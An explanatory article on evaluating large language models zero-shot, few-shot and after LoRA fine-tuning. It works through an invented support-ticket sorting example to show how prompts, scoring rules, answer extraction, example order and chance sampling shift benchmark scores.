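# Zero-shot, few-shot and LoRA fine-tuning as ways to evaluate large language models: what each measures and how the results can mislead

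## The three settings and the question each one answers

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text one token (usually a word or part of one) at a time. Its output depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The weights don't change after training unless someone trains the model further.

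Evaluating a model means giving it tasks with known answers and counting how often it gets them right. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, with a scoring method, that different people can run on different models. People with a particular job in mind often build their own test instead. Either kind of test can be run in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains only the instruction. In the few-shot setting, it also includes a few solved examples. In the third setting, the evaluator first trains a small add-on to the model on labelled examples, most often by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). One model can get three quite different scores on the same test depending on the setting.

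### One job, three piles of data

In an invented example, an online shop wants a model to sort its support tickets into four classes: billing, delivery, fault and account. Staff have labelled 3,200 old tickets by hand, and the shop divides them into three piles with no overlap.

The model learns from the training set of 2,000 tickets. The evaluator uses the validation set of 200 tickets to make choices, such as which of five wordings of the instruction works best, and uses the test set of 1,000 tickets only for the final score. The validation and test sets are kept separate because even if all five wordings are equally good, one will score highest on any given set of tickets by luck. If the evaluator picked that wording on the test set and reported its score there, luck would inflate the reported score.

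NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, counts getting this wrong among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in eliciting a model's capabilities. The guide suggests setting aside two to five items to inspect by hand, then using 70–80% of the rest to tune prompts and settings and 20–30% for the reported result. The shop instead uses 200 tickets for tuning and 1,000 for the result. That is defensible, since the guide treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and the absolute size of each set as what matters, but 200 tickets are too few to distinguish reliably between prompts that perform similarly.

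### The same ticket in each setting

Here is a zero-shot prompt for one test ticket, whose correct label is billing:

```
Sort the support ticket into one of four classes:
billing, delivery, fault, account.
Reply with the class name only.

Ticket: Tracking says delivered on Monday but there is
nothing here. Please refund me.
Class:
```

A model could reasonably answer "delivery". The shop sends every refund request to billing, whatever caused it, and nothing in the prompt mentions that. A few-shot prompt can convey the rule without stating it:

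```
Sort the support ticket into one of four classes:
billing, delivery, fault, account.
Reply with the class name only.

Ticket: The lamp arrived smashed and I want my money back.
Class: billing

Ticket: Can you leave the parcel with my neighbour?
Class: delivery

Ticket: The app closes whenever I open my invoices.
Class: fault

Ticket: I need to change the email I log in with.
Class: account

Ticket: Tracking says delivered on Monday but there is
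nothing here. Please refund me.
Class:
```

Each solved ticket is a demonstration, and k is the number of demonstrations, so here k = 4. The demonstrations come from the training set. The model's weights do not change, and nothing carries over from one prompt to the next, so each prompt repeats the same four demonstrations.

For LoRA fine-tuning the shop writes all 2,000 training tickets into a file, one record to a line. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, accepts records made of a prompt and the completion the model ought to give:

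```
{"prompt": "Sort the support ticket into one of four classes:
billing, delivery, fault, account. Reply with the class name
only.\n\nTicket: The lamp arrived smashed and I want my money
back.\nClass:", "completion": " billing"}
```

(In the real file this is on a single line.) The training program goes through the file, usually several times, and adjusts the add-on to make the right completion more likely. LoRA freezes all the original weights and trains two small matrices for each weight matrix it is applied to, adding their product to the original. For conversational data, Together AI, a company that hosts such training, by default measures error only on the model's side of the exchange, so the model learns to produce the label and not to write tickets. At test time the prompt looks just like the zero-shot one.

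| | Zero-shot | Few-shot | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instruction and ticket | Instruction, k solved tickets, then the ticket | Instruction and ticket, laid out as in training |
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Originals frozen, plus a small trained add-on |
| Labels that shape the answers | 0 | k (4 here) | 2,000 |
| Labels for choosing between versions | Up to 200 | Up to 200 | Up to 200 |
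| Choices left to the evaluator | Wording, layout, form of the answer | The same, and which examples, how many, in what order | Wording and layout, and the add-on's size, the length of training, the size of each training step |
| Question | What does a user get from an instruction? | What does the model do once someone has shown it the task? | What does the model reach after training on these labels? |

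All three need the 1,000 test labels for marking, so "zero-shot" never means that an evaluation comes free of labelled data.

### Where the terms come from

The names zero-shot and few-shot come from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Until then, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task was to fine-tune it, updating its weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The GPT-3 paper left the weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt. Few-shot meant as many demonstrations as the prompt had room for, typically 10 to 100, while one-shot meant a single demonstration and zero-shot meant an instruction with none. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The paper listed fine-tuning alongside these settings but did not try it on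 GPT-3. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 in two ways. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, full fine-tuning, in which all 175 billion weights may change, scored 73.8%. LoRA scored 73.4% while training only 4.7 million values, a difference smaller than the half-point fluctuation the paper reported on that test. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scored 91.7% and full fine-tuning 89.5%.

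"Zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no examples of the task. Brown and colleagues intended their terms to be neutral on whether a model learns the task when prompted or recognises something it saw in training. A zero-shot score can therefore come from a model whose developer trained it heavily on very similar tasks, or even on the test items themselves.

### What each score tells the shop

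A zero-shot score measures how well the model would work for the shop with only a written instruction, so it also depends on how good the instruction is. Adding "refund requests always go to billing" to the prompt above would probably raise the score without changing the model. Brown and colleagues thought the setting could be "unfairly hard" for this reason, since even a person may not be able to tell from a bare request what form the answer should take.

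In 2020 zero-shot was the weakest of the three settings. Instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, changed that. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a model of 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets, leaving out every dataset of the kind being tested. With the instruction wording chosen on separate data, the tuned model beat GPT-3's zero-shot score on 20 of 25 datasets and its few-shot score on 10. The same tuning made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks. Developers now routinely release instruction-tuned models, and the public scoreboards have adapted their tests to them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* prescribes clear instructions and no demonstrations for all models, because that fits the way current models work. Epoch AI, a research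 group that publishes its own benchmark runs, tests only instruction-tuned versions and uses zero-shot prompts for its science and competition-mathematics questions.

A few-shot score measures how well the model does the shop's task after seeing some finished examples. The examples can teach a convention, like the refund rule, or show the form the answer should take, and the score does not separate the two. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that on school and competition mathematics, examples helped strong models almost entirely by showing the form of the answer. With the scoring corrected, eight worked examples did about as well as none, or worse, in most comparisons, though older or very small models did gain. This probably doesn't carry over to support tickets, because a strong model already knows how to do arithmetic but has no way of knowing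 where this shop files its refunds.

A LoRA score measures how well a model could do for the shop after training on its 2,000 labels. The score depends on the model, the labels and the training run, so a different 2,000 tickets would give a different number. LoRA is also the setting that fewest people can run. Zero-shot and few-shot testing need only the ability to send text to a model, while LoRA needs either a copy of the weights or a provider willing to do the training. OpenAI has been restricting the second option. On 7 May 2026 it notified users of its self-serve fine-tuning platform that availability would change. A developer's forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes the company's email as letting existing active customers start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

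### A score as a function

Because so much besides the model goes into a score, it helps to write the ingredients down. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of 30 models, defines each run by a scenario (the task and its data), an adaptation method (prompting or fine-tuning, whatever turns a general model into one that does the task) and a metric. For comparing the three settings it pays to split adaptation in two, the prompt and the trained add-on, or adapter:

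S(M, a, p, r, T) = [ r(o₁, y₁) + r(o₂, y₂) + … + r(oₙ, yₙ) ] / n

M is the model and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The letter a stands for the adapter, which zero-shot and few-shot tests don't use. The prompt template p is the fixed text that each ticket goes into, including any demonstrations. The test set T contains n tickets with their correct labels y₁ to yₙ. The output oᵢ is what M produces, with the adapter attached if there is one, when given ticket i inside p. The scoring rule r finds the answer in the output, compares it with the label, and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

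Moving from zero-shot to few-shot changes p, while moving from zero-shot to LoRA changes a. If anything else changes at the same time, the difference in scores no longer measures the difference between the settings.

People tend to forget the scoring rule. Before Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, widely used evaluation software took the last number in a model's output as its answer to a mathematics problem, although zero-shot outputs often put the answer in a designated box. The software therefore marked correct answers wrong, and few-shot prompting looked better than it was because the examples led models to finish in the way the software expected. The error was in r, but it was mistaken for a finding about p. In a starker case from Epoch AI, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, where random guessing would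 average 25%. The model often failed to put its answer in the required form, and the rule gave no points when that happened.

M can also be a source of error, because a model's name does not fully specify it. Two providers may serve the same model with different limits on text length, or with the weights rounded to save memory, and NAAIMES advises recording which provider ran it.

### How far chance can move a score

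Suppose the shop's zero-shot run gets 620 of the 1,000 test tickets right, a score of 62%. Another 1,000 tickets from the same inbox would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error is the usual measure of how different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. For right-or-wrong marking, with score s on n items, the standard error is then

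√( s(1 − s) / n ) = √( 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives the customary 95% confidence interval, here about 59% to 65%. On the 200 validation tickets the same score would have a standard error of 3.4 points, which is why that pile is blunt: two prompts that really differ by two points will often come out in the wrong order. Precision is expensive as well. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tickets.

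The formula assumes that the tickets are independent. If forty of them complain about the same broken checkout page, the model will tend to get them all right or all wrong, so they carry much less information than forty unrelated tickets. Miller gives a correction for such clusters. It roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, from 0.44 to 1.34, but hardly changed it on another reading test, RACE-H. An evaluator who runs every ticket five times should average the five marks for each ticket and calculate the standard error from those averages, because the 5,000 results are not independent either.

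NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula gives valid intervals for the wider population but intervals that are too wide for the fixed set. The shop wants to know the accuracy on next month's tickets, so 1.5 points is the right figure, as long as those tickets resemble the old ones.

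The standard error covers chance in the draw of T and, when the model's answers vary from run to run, chance in the answers. It does not cover a poor prompt or a faulty scoring rule, which can easily matter more. In October 2024 Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same benchmark 16 times and got 55%, plus or minus 3. Epoch attributes the ten-point gap to differences in evaluation settings, but it could not establish which ones because people who report scores often leave out their prompt and temperature.

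## Running a zero-shot evaluation

To turn the file of tickets into a final percentage, the evaluator makes a series of choices, and several of them can change the score by more than its standard error. *Concepts & Architecture*, a guide to the open-source LM Evaluation Harness maintained by the non-profit lab EleutherAI, describes the usual steps. The software turns each row of the dataset into a prompt, sends it to the model, collects the response, extracts the answer, compares it with the label and averages the scores.

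### Building the prompt

The instruction has to describe the job, list the permitted answers and specify the form of the reply. The shop's prompt does this, but it leaves out the rule that refunds go to billing. If the shop wants to know how the model would do for a colleague who types a quick request, the short prompt is the right test. If it wants to know how well the model sorts tickets when given full instructions, the rule belongs in the prompt. Either way, the shop first settles the wording and layout on the validation tickets, since changing only these can shift a score.

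Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in a particular format, with special markers at the start of each user and model turn, and a model may do worse without them. A hosted chat service inserts the markers itself, but anyone running downloaded weights has to add them, which in the harness means adding `--apply_chat_template` to the command. EleutherAI's *Chat Templates* describes two optional extras: a system instruction before the conversation, and an opening for the model's reply, such as "The answer is:", which the model has to continue.

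Small errors in the prompt format can distort zero-shot results. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Falcon-7B, whose chat format omitted the space at the end of the prompt. On all 64 test items, the model's most likely next token was a space or a line break, although the evaluation required a number. Evaluators should print one finished prompt exactly as the model receives it and read it through to the last character.

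### Setting the reasoning allowance

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The evaluator controls how much they write, usually through an effort setting and a cap on output tokens. If the cap is too low, the reply stops before the answer appears and the scoring rule counts it as wrong.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes problems its staff had running open models through different hosting companies. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needed more than 32,000 output tokens, and several hosts allowed fewer. Some hosts returned empty or truncated replies well below the limit. One host never received the effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. For its public results, Epoch AI almost always clears such errors before it reports a score. The shop can do the same by recording why each reply ended and rerunning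 the requests that failed.

Evaluators also need to choose the temperature deliberately. Epoch AI compared four published programs for running GPQA Diamond and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 among them, so readers learn very little from "we used the defaults".

### Marking by probability

When a task has a fixed set of answers, an evaluator can get the model's answer in two ways. One is to have the model generate a reply and read the answer from it. The other is to calculate how probable each permitted answer is as a continuation of the prompt and take the most probable one, without generating any text.

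For a prompt q and an answer a made of tokens t₁ to t_ℓ, the probability method computes

score(a) = log P(t₁ | q) + log P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log P(t_ℓ | q, t₁, …, t_ℓ₋₁)

and picks the answer with the highest score. Every term is zero or negative, so long answers tend to lose simply because they are long. The usual remedy is to divide by length:

normalised score(a) = score(a) / ℓ

Suppose the shop renamed its billing class "billing and refunds". For the ticket about the missing parcel, the model gives "delivery" a probability of 0.20 and the three tokens of "billing and refunds" probabilities of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.6. (All these figures are invented.) If each label's score is the sum of its tokens' natural log probabilities, "delivery" scores −1.61 and "billing and refunds" scores −3.10, so the model's answer is delivery. Dividing each score by the label's number of tokens gives −1.61 and −1.03,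 so the same model's answer is now billing, which is correct.

There is no agreed way to measure answer length. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* argues against counting tokens because two models that assign the same probability to every string, but split text into tokens differently, would get different scores. The harness counted bytes when that post was written, but EleutherAI's current code for the same metric, `acc_norm`, counts characters. By default, the harness reports both plain and normalised accuracy for every multiple-choice task, and an evaluator who reports whichever is higher is in effect choosing the scoring method on the test set.

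Normalisation doesn't remove the effect of wording. Two phrasings of the same answer can score differently because rarer words get lower probabilities (*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, 2026). Wei and colleagues ran into a related problem. A model may spread the probability of a "yes" answer over many ways of saying yes, leaving little on the word itself. They solved this by listing the permitted answers in the prompt, as the shop's prompt does.

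### When the two methods disagree

Here are some invented probabilities for the first token of the reply to the same ticket, with the original class names. The correct answer is billing.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| This | 0.70 |
| delivery | 0.12 |
| billing | 0.09 |
| fault | 0.02 |
| account | 0.01 |
| all others | 0.06 |

The probability method compares only the four class names, and it marks the model wrong because "delivery" has a higher probability than "billing". When the model writes its answer freely, it produces "This is a refund request, so it goes to billing", which a human reader would mark right. The four class names together have only 24% of the probability, so the method is comparing words the model was unlikely to write at that point.

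Guo and colleagues call that total the option mass, and they found cases far worse than this one. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from five numbers. Many of the models were about to answer the quoted question instead. On Qwen3-4B, the five numbers together typically held less than one part in a hundred trillion of the probability, but the software still returned a forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at telling which questions a reader would get right. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the typical option mass rose above one half on all nine models, and the forecasts became somewhat better than chance.

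Guo and colleagues recommend measuring the option mass and distrusting the score if the median is below 0.5. They also recommend looking at the most likely next token, letting the model write freely on some items to see what it is doing, and checking that no two options begin with the same token. These checks are especially important for the shop, because a support ticket is also quoted text, and some customers end theirs with a question or request.

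The gap between the two methods also appears in ordinary benchmark runs. *Look at the Text* (2024) ran instruction-tuned models zero-shot on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Gemma-7B scored 30.2% when graded by first-token probability and 50.8% when graded by its written answers. Mistral-7B scored 53.2% and 53.6%, so the gap varies by model. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found the first-token method more sensitive to the prompt's format, and warned against it especially where a model is likely to refuse to answer.

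### Three scores for one benchmark

In 2023, LLaMA, then the top model on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, scored much lower on MMLU there than in its developers' own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software. Three programs ran the same questions but scored the answers differently. MMLU's original code compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM, the software behind *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, checked the letter the model would write. The harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together.

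| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The harness ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, while the original code and HELM ranked it below. The harness wasn't simply stricter, since GPT-NeoX-20B scored seven points higher under it. The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether they named the subject. That probably mattered less, because the prompts in the original code and HELM differed slightly too, yet their results agreed closely. These were few-shot runs with five examples, but the same marking rules apply to zero-shot prompts, where a model has fewer cues to answer with just a letter. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most likely next word is "Zygote". The original code still marks the answer correct if the model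 gives the right letter a higher probability than the other three, while HELM marks it wrong.

Volunteers then rewrote the harness's version of MMLU to match the original. The harness now also makes the evaluator's choice explicit. EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* lists four ready-made layouts for the same data, and a label after the task's name selects one:

```
lm-eval run --tasks tickets@mcqa --model hf --model_args pretrained=MODEL
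lm-eval run --tasks tickets@generate --model hf --model_args pretrained=MODEL
```

`mcqa` lists the classes as A to D and compares the probabilities of the letters. `generate` prompts the model to end its reply with "The best answer is" and a letter, then looks for that letter. The other two are `cloze`, which scores the text of each class without listing the classes in the prompt, and `cot`, which prompts the model for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer.

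The choice of scoring method still matters in 2026. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how rounding a small model's weights to 4 bits to save memory changes its accuracy. For one model, on the same 2,000 items, accuracy rose 9.8 points with length-normalised cloze scoring and 0.8 points with unnormalised cloze scoring, but fell 13.6 points with lettered options. Averaging the lettered result over two orders of the options reduced the fall to 7.3 points. All the models in the study had fewer than two billion weights, and models that small often struggle with lettered options, so the differences between scoring methods may well be smaller for large models.

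Written answers are the better choice for the shop because they are what it will use. They are often the only choice. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, had every model write its answer letter because many companies' services, including the one for Claude 3, don't return token probabilities. Probability marking remains common for open models. Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, used it for zero-shot tests and ran each test three times, with the options in a different order each time. Tables that mix the two methods can mislead. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) marked open models by probability and closed ones by generated text, so any gap between the two groups is partly due to the different marking rules.

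### Finding the answer in the reply

Answer extraction turns each of the model's replies into an answer that can be marked. The shop starts with a strict rule that removes spaces and the final full stop, ignores capitals, and accepts the reply only if what remains is one of the four class names. On the 1,000 test tickets, this rule gives 570 right, 360 wrong and 70 unreadable replies.

Counting the 70 unreadable replies as wrong gives a score of 57%. If the other 930 replies were marked correctly, the model chose the right class on between 57% and 64% of tickets. A member of staff then reads the 70 and writes down which class each reply names, without seeing the correct label. Fifty name the correct class, most of them in full sentences like "This belongs under billing", and the other 20 name the wrong class or none. The score becomes 620 out of 1,000, or 62%.

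Leaving out the 70 unreadable tickets would have been quicker and given a similar result, 570 out of 930, or 61.3%. But that figure is a fair estimate for all the tickets only if the model does equally well on the readable and unreadable ones. Here it got 71% of the unreadable ones right. Another model might give its vaguest replies to the tickets it finds hardest, and leaving those out would overstate its accuracy.

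Both 57% and 62% are worth reporting. If the shop's software will accept only a bare class name, it would get a usable, correct label 57% of the time. The model chooses the correct class 62% of the time.

Current practice is to record unreadable answers but give them no credit. *Standard Scorers*, documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes rules that score these answers zero and tag them as either an invalid format or no response. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) looks first for the answer marker that its prompt asked for, then tries a series of fallback patterns. It sorts the results into correct, wrong, extraction failure and hard failure (a crash, a timeout or missing output). For a set of 50 mathematics problems, *GEMS* (2026) also had a person read every answer that the script had marked wrong. Correct answers that the script had missed received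 credit, while replies that hit the length limit were still counted as wrong.

Reading only the replies that the software can't read would still miss many marking errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open models on 15 zero-shot tasks and compared pattern-based marking with the verdicts of another language model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. Every model was told to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. On multiple-choice questions, pattern-based marking lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places. Only half a point of that loss came from replies the pattern couldn't read. In nearly all the other cases, the software found a correct answer but marked it wrong. Gemma-3 27B lost no points under the same marking.

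Errors of this kind are often simple. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available rule for extracting answers to a multilingual mathematics test. The rule treats every full stop as a decimal point and deletes the zeros after it, so it would turn the German 1.000, which means one thousand, into 1.

A looser rule can mark wrong answers as correct. One of the UK AISI rules checks only whether the right answer appears anywhere in the reply, so a model that listed all four classes would score 100%. Reasoning text creates the same risk, since a model may mention delivery and fault before it settles on billing. Since July 2025, the harness has been able to remove some models' reasoning before marking, according to EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*. It can also apply a strict and a flexible rule to the same replies and report both scores, as EleutherAI's *Scoring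 & Metrics* explains. A large gap between the two scores is a reason to read the replies.

So the shop should also read a sample from the 570 and the 360, since hand-checking only the failures can raise a score but never lower it. If it then improves the rule, it should test the new version on the validation tickets and apply it to every model and setting it compares. Correcting one model's replies by hand and leaving another's to the script would bring back the problem the shop set out to fix.

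Another approach is constrained decoding, which prevents unreadable answers by letting the model choose only tokens that fit the required format. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) used it at temperature 0 to obtain scores in a fixed form. It suits the shop if the finished system will also use constrained decoding. Like probability marking, though, it forces the model to name a class even when it would otherwise have asked for more information or refused.

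### What the 62% shows

To be marked correct, the model has to understand the instruction, sort the ticket correctly and reply in a format the marking rule can process. A reply marked wrong doesn't show which of these steps failed. Mai and Liang found that Claude 3 answered MMLU questions in full sentences until they added "Answer with only a single letter" to the prompt. If they had marked those full sentences without changing the prompt, the model would have seemed not to know history and law.

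A low zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The shop can get better evidence by sorting the errors. If most of the 380 remaining mistakes are refund requests filed under delivery, the model can read tickets well enough but lacks the shop's rule for filing them. If the mistakes are scattered and some make no sense, the model is more likely to lack the ability, though a better prompt could still change the result.

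A high score is better evidence, because it is hard to get 900 tickets out of 1,000 right by accident. The shop should still compare its score with that of a program that always answers with the most common class. If 55% of tickets were about delivery, that program would score 55%, and 62% would be a poor result.

Even a high score doesn't show that the model can do a task it wasn't trained on, since "zero-shot" describes only the prompt. Researchers have sometimes used a stricter meaning. In their 2021 experiments on instruction tuning, Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and treated a dataset as unseen only if the tuning had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. Some earlier work had excluded only the dataset itself. Wei and colleagues also excluded paraphrase datasets from the tuning when testing whether a model can tell that one sentence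 follows from another, because the two tasks are so similar.

This took a lot of compute because each cluster tested needed its own model, tuned on all the other clusters, and one tuning run took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. The rule also covered only the tuning data. Before tuning, the model had trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, which could have contained examples of almost any task.

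By that standard, the shop's test counts as zero-shot only if the developer kept every dataset of sorted customer messages out of the model's instruction tuning. The shop can't check this for a model it rents, and customer service is an obvious subject for a developer to train on.

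## Running a few-shot evaluation: choosing, ordering and counting the examples

When the shop puts four solved tickets in front of each test ticket, the same model scores 68% instead of 62%. The run works as before, but the shop now has to decide which of the 2,000 training tickets to show, how many, in what order, how many from each class, and whether to explain each answer. On some models, changing just one of these choices has moved a score by far more than six points.

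### The order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 possible orders of four examples on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to be labelled positive or negative, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. The same four examples gave more than 85% accuracy in some orders and about 50%, which is what guessing would give, in others. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that changing only the order moved a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights from 54.3% to 93.4%. With only two examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive review did.

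How well an order works for one model does little to predict how well it works for another. Lu and colleagues found an order with which the largest GPT-2 model scored 88.7% and the next largest scored 51.6%. Across the 24 orders, the scores of the 2.7-billion and 175-billion GPT-3 models were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Adding examples raised the average score, but the differences between orders stayed large. A bigger model reduced those differences on only some tasks. The largest GPT-3's scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on SST-2 and 1.7 on AG News, which sorts news stories into four classes, but 7.3 on a test of whether a sentence is subjective.

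Those models predate instruction tuning, and the largest current models are probably less sensitive to order. But order was still a problem in late 2025, when *Order Matters* (2025) reported that good examples often gave poor results in a bad order, and that orders which work everywhere are hard to find. The shop should run several random orders and average the scores. It could also reshuffle the examples for every ticket, but the score would then describe a mixture of prompts, and the shop will probably use only one.

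### Label bias and a correction for it

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the 2.7-billion-parameter model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, accuracy was lower with one example than with none (25.9% against 36.0%), because the model kept repeating the topic of that example. It also chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the test contained equal numbers of each.

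The shop's prompt ends with an account ticket, so a model with the second bias would put too many tickets under account. The shop can check by comparing how often the model predicts each class on the validation tickets with how often staff assigned it. Lu and colleagues found that most bad orders produced very lopsided predictions, and they used this to choose an order without labels. They had the model write its own unlabelled test sentences, ran every order on them, and kept the orders whose predictions were spread most evenly over the classes. This improved accuracy by a relative 13% across eleven tasks. The method suits tests with classes of similar size, and the tickets in an inbox may not be split that evenly.

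Zhao and colleagues correct the probabilities instead. They put a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the test item would go and record the probability of each label. Whatever the model favours there, it favours because of the prompt and its training. For a real input, the corrected prediction is the label v with the largest value of

p(v) / c(v)

where p(v) is the label's probability for the real input and c(v) its probability for the meaningless one. Both sets of probabilities are first rescaled so that they add up to one over the permitted labels.

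In their two-label example the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being Positive and so a 38.2% chance of being Negative. Suppose a real review then gets 58% Positive and 42% Negative. (These two figures are invented.) Uncorrected, the answer is Positive. The corrected values are

Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94

Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

and the answer becomes Negative. With two labels the correction simply moves the threshold, so the model now has to give Positive more than 61.8%, where 50% used to be enough. For another sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 68% would have given 94% accuracy on the validation data.

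On AG News, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% with four examples, and from 43.9% to 73.9% with none. An evaluator who corrected only the few-shot run would report a 42-point gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy. The gap is 12 points if both runs are corrected and 17 if neither is. On SST-2, where the same model already scored 93.6% with four examples, the correction added less than a point.

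The method requires the label probabilities, which many hosted services don't return, and it doesn't eliminate the effect of example order. When Lu and colleagues applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, accuracy rose substantially but still varied widely between orders.

### What a model takes from the examples

Correct labels in the examples can matter less than one might expect to a model's few-shot score. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels with ones picked at random from the task's own classes. It tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, each scored in two ways, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The models still generally did better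 than with no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. In most set-ups, replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the class names with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Examples that contained only texts or only labels helped little or not at all. So the examples mostly showed these models what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how the two are laid out. The models had already learned in training which texts are positive and which are negative.

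Min and colleagues averaged over many datasets, and results on individual datasets differ. With one model, random labels lowered the score on a set of financial news phrases by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also warn that examples may not help if the model hasn't already learned the link between a task's texts and labels. The shop's refund rule looks like such a task.

More recent models can learn a link that goes against their training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on pictures that contradict what they had learned. The probability of the correct answer rose sharply as the number of examples went from 0 to 16, but hardly changed on ordinary pictures.

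Correctly labelled examples can still lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with 32 correct SST-2 examples and replaced some with edited sentences that had the opposite meaning, such as "I can't say" in place of "I can say". They updated the labels to keep every example correct. With all 32 replaced, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with neutral statements of fact did only mild harm, which suggests that the model had picked up a misleading pattern and not merely lost track of the task. The accuracy of the largest Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models hardly changed.

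The position of the edited examples also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last and 72.9% when they were placed at random. Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first.

For the shop, this means drawing examples at random within each class, then reading them to check that they are typical. Four furious complaints, or four tickets that all begin "I don't want", could be correctly labelled but would be unlike most of the inbox. Using one ticket per class keeps any class from being the majority in the prompt, but it doesn't reflect an inbox in which most tickets are about delivery. The shop can use the validation tickets to check whether that matters.

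If the shop is comparing several models, all of them should see the same examples. *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one fixed list for each dataset and number of examples, repeated word for word for every model and method. Since a list may happen to suit one model, it is safer to test every model on the same several lists.

### Examples with written reasoning

An example can show just the answer or also the steps that lead to it. Reasoning doesn't always help with sorting text. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested this on AG News without examples, running every configuration five times. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini from 83.1% to 86.9% but lowered GPT-5.2 from 87.8% to 86.5%. The shop still has one good reason to add an explanation, since "refund request, so billing" states the rule that the label only implies.

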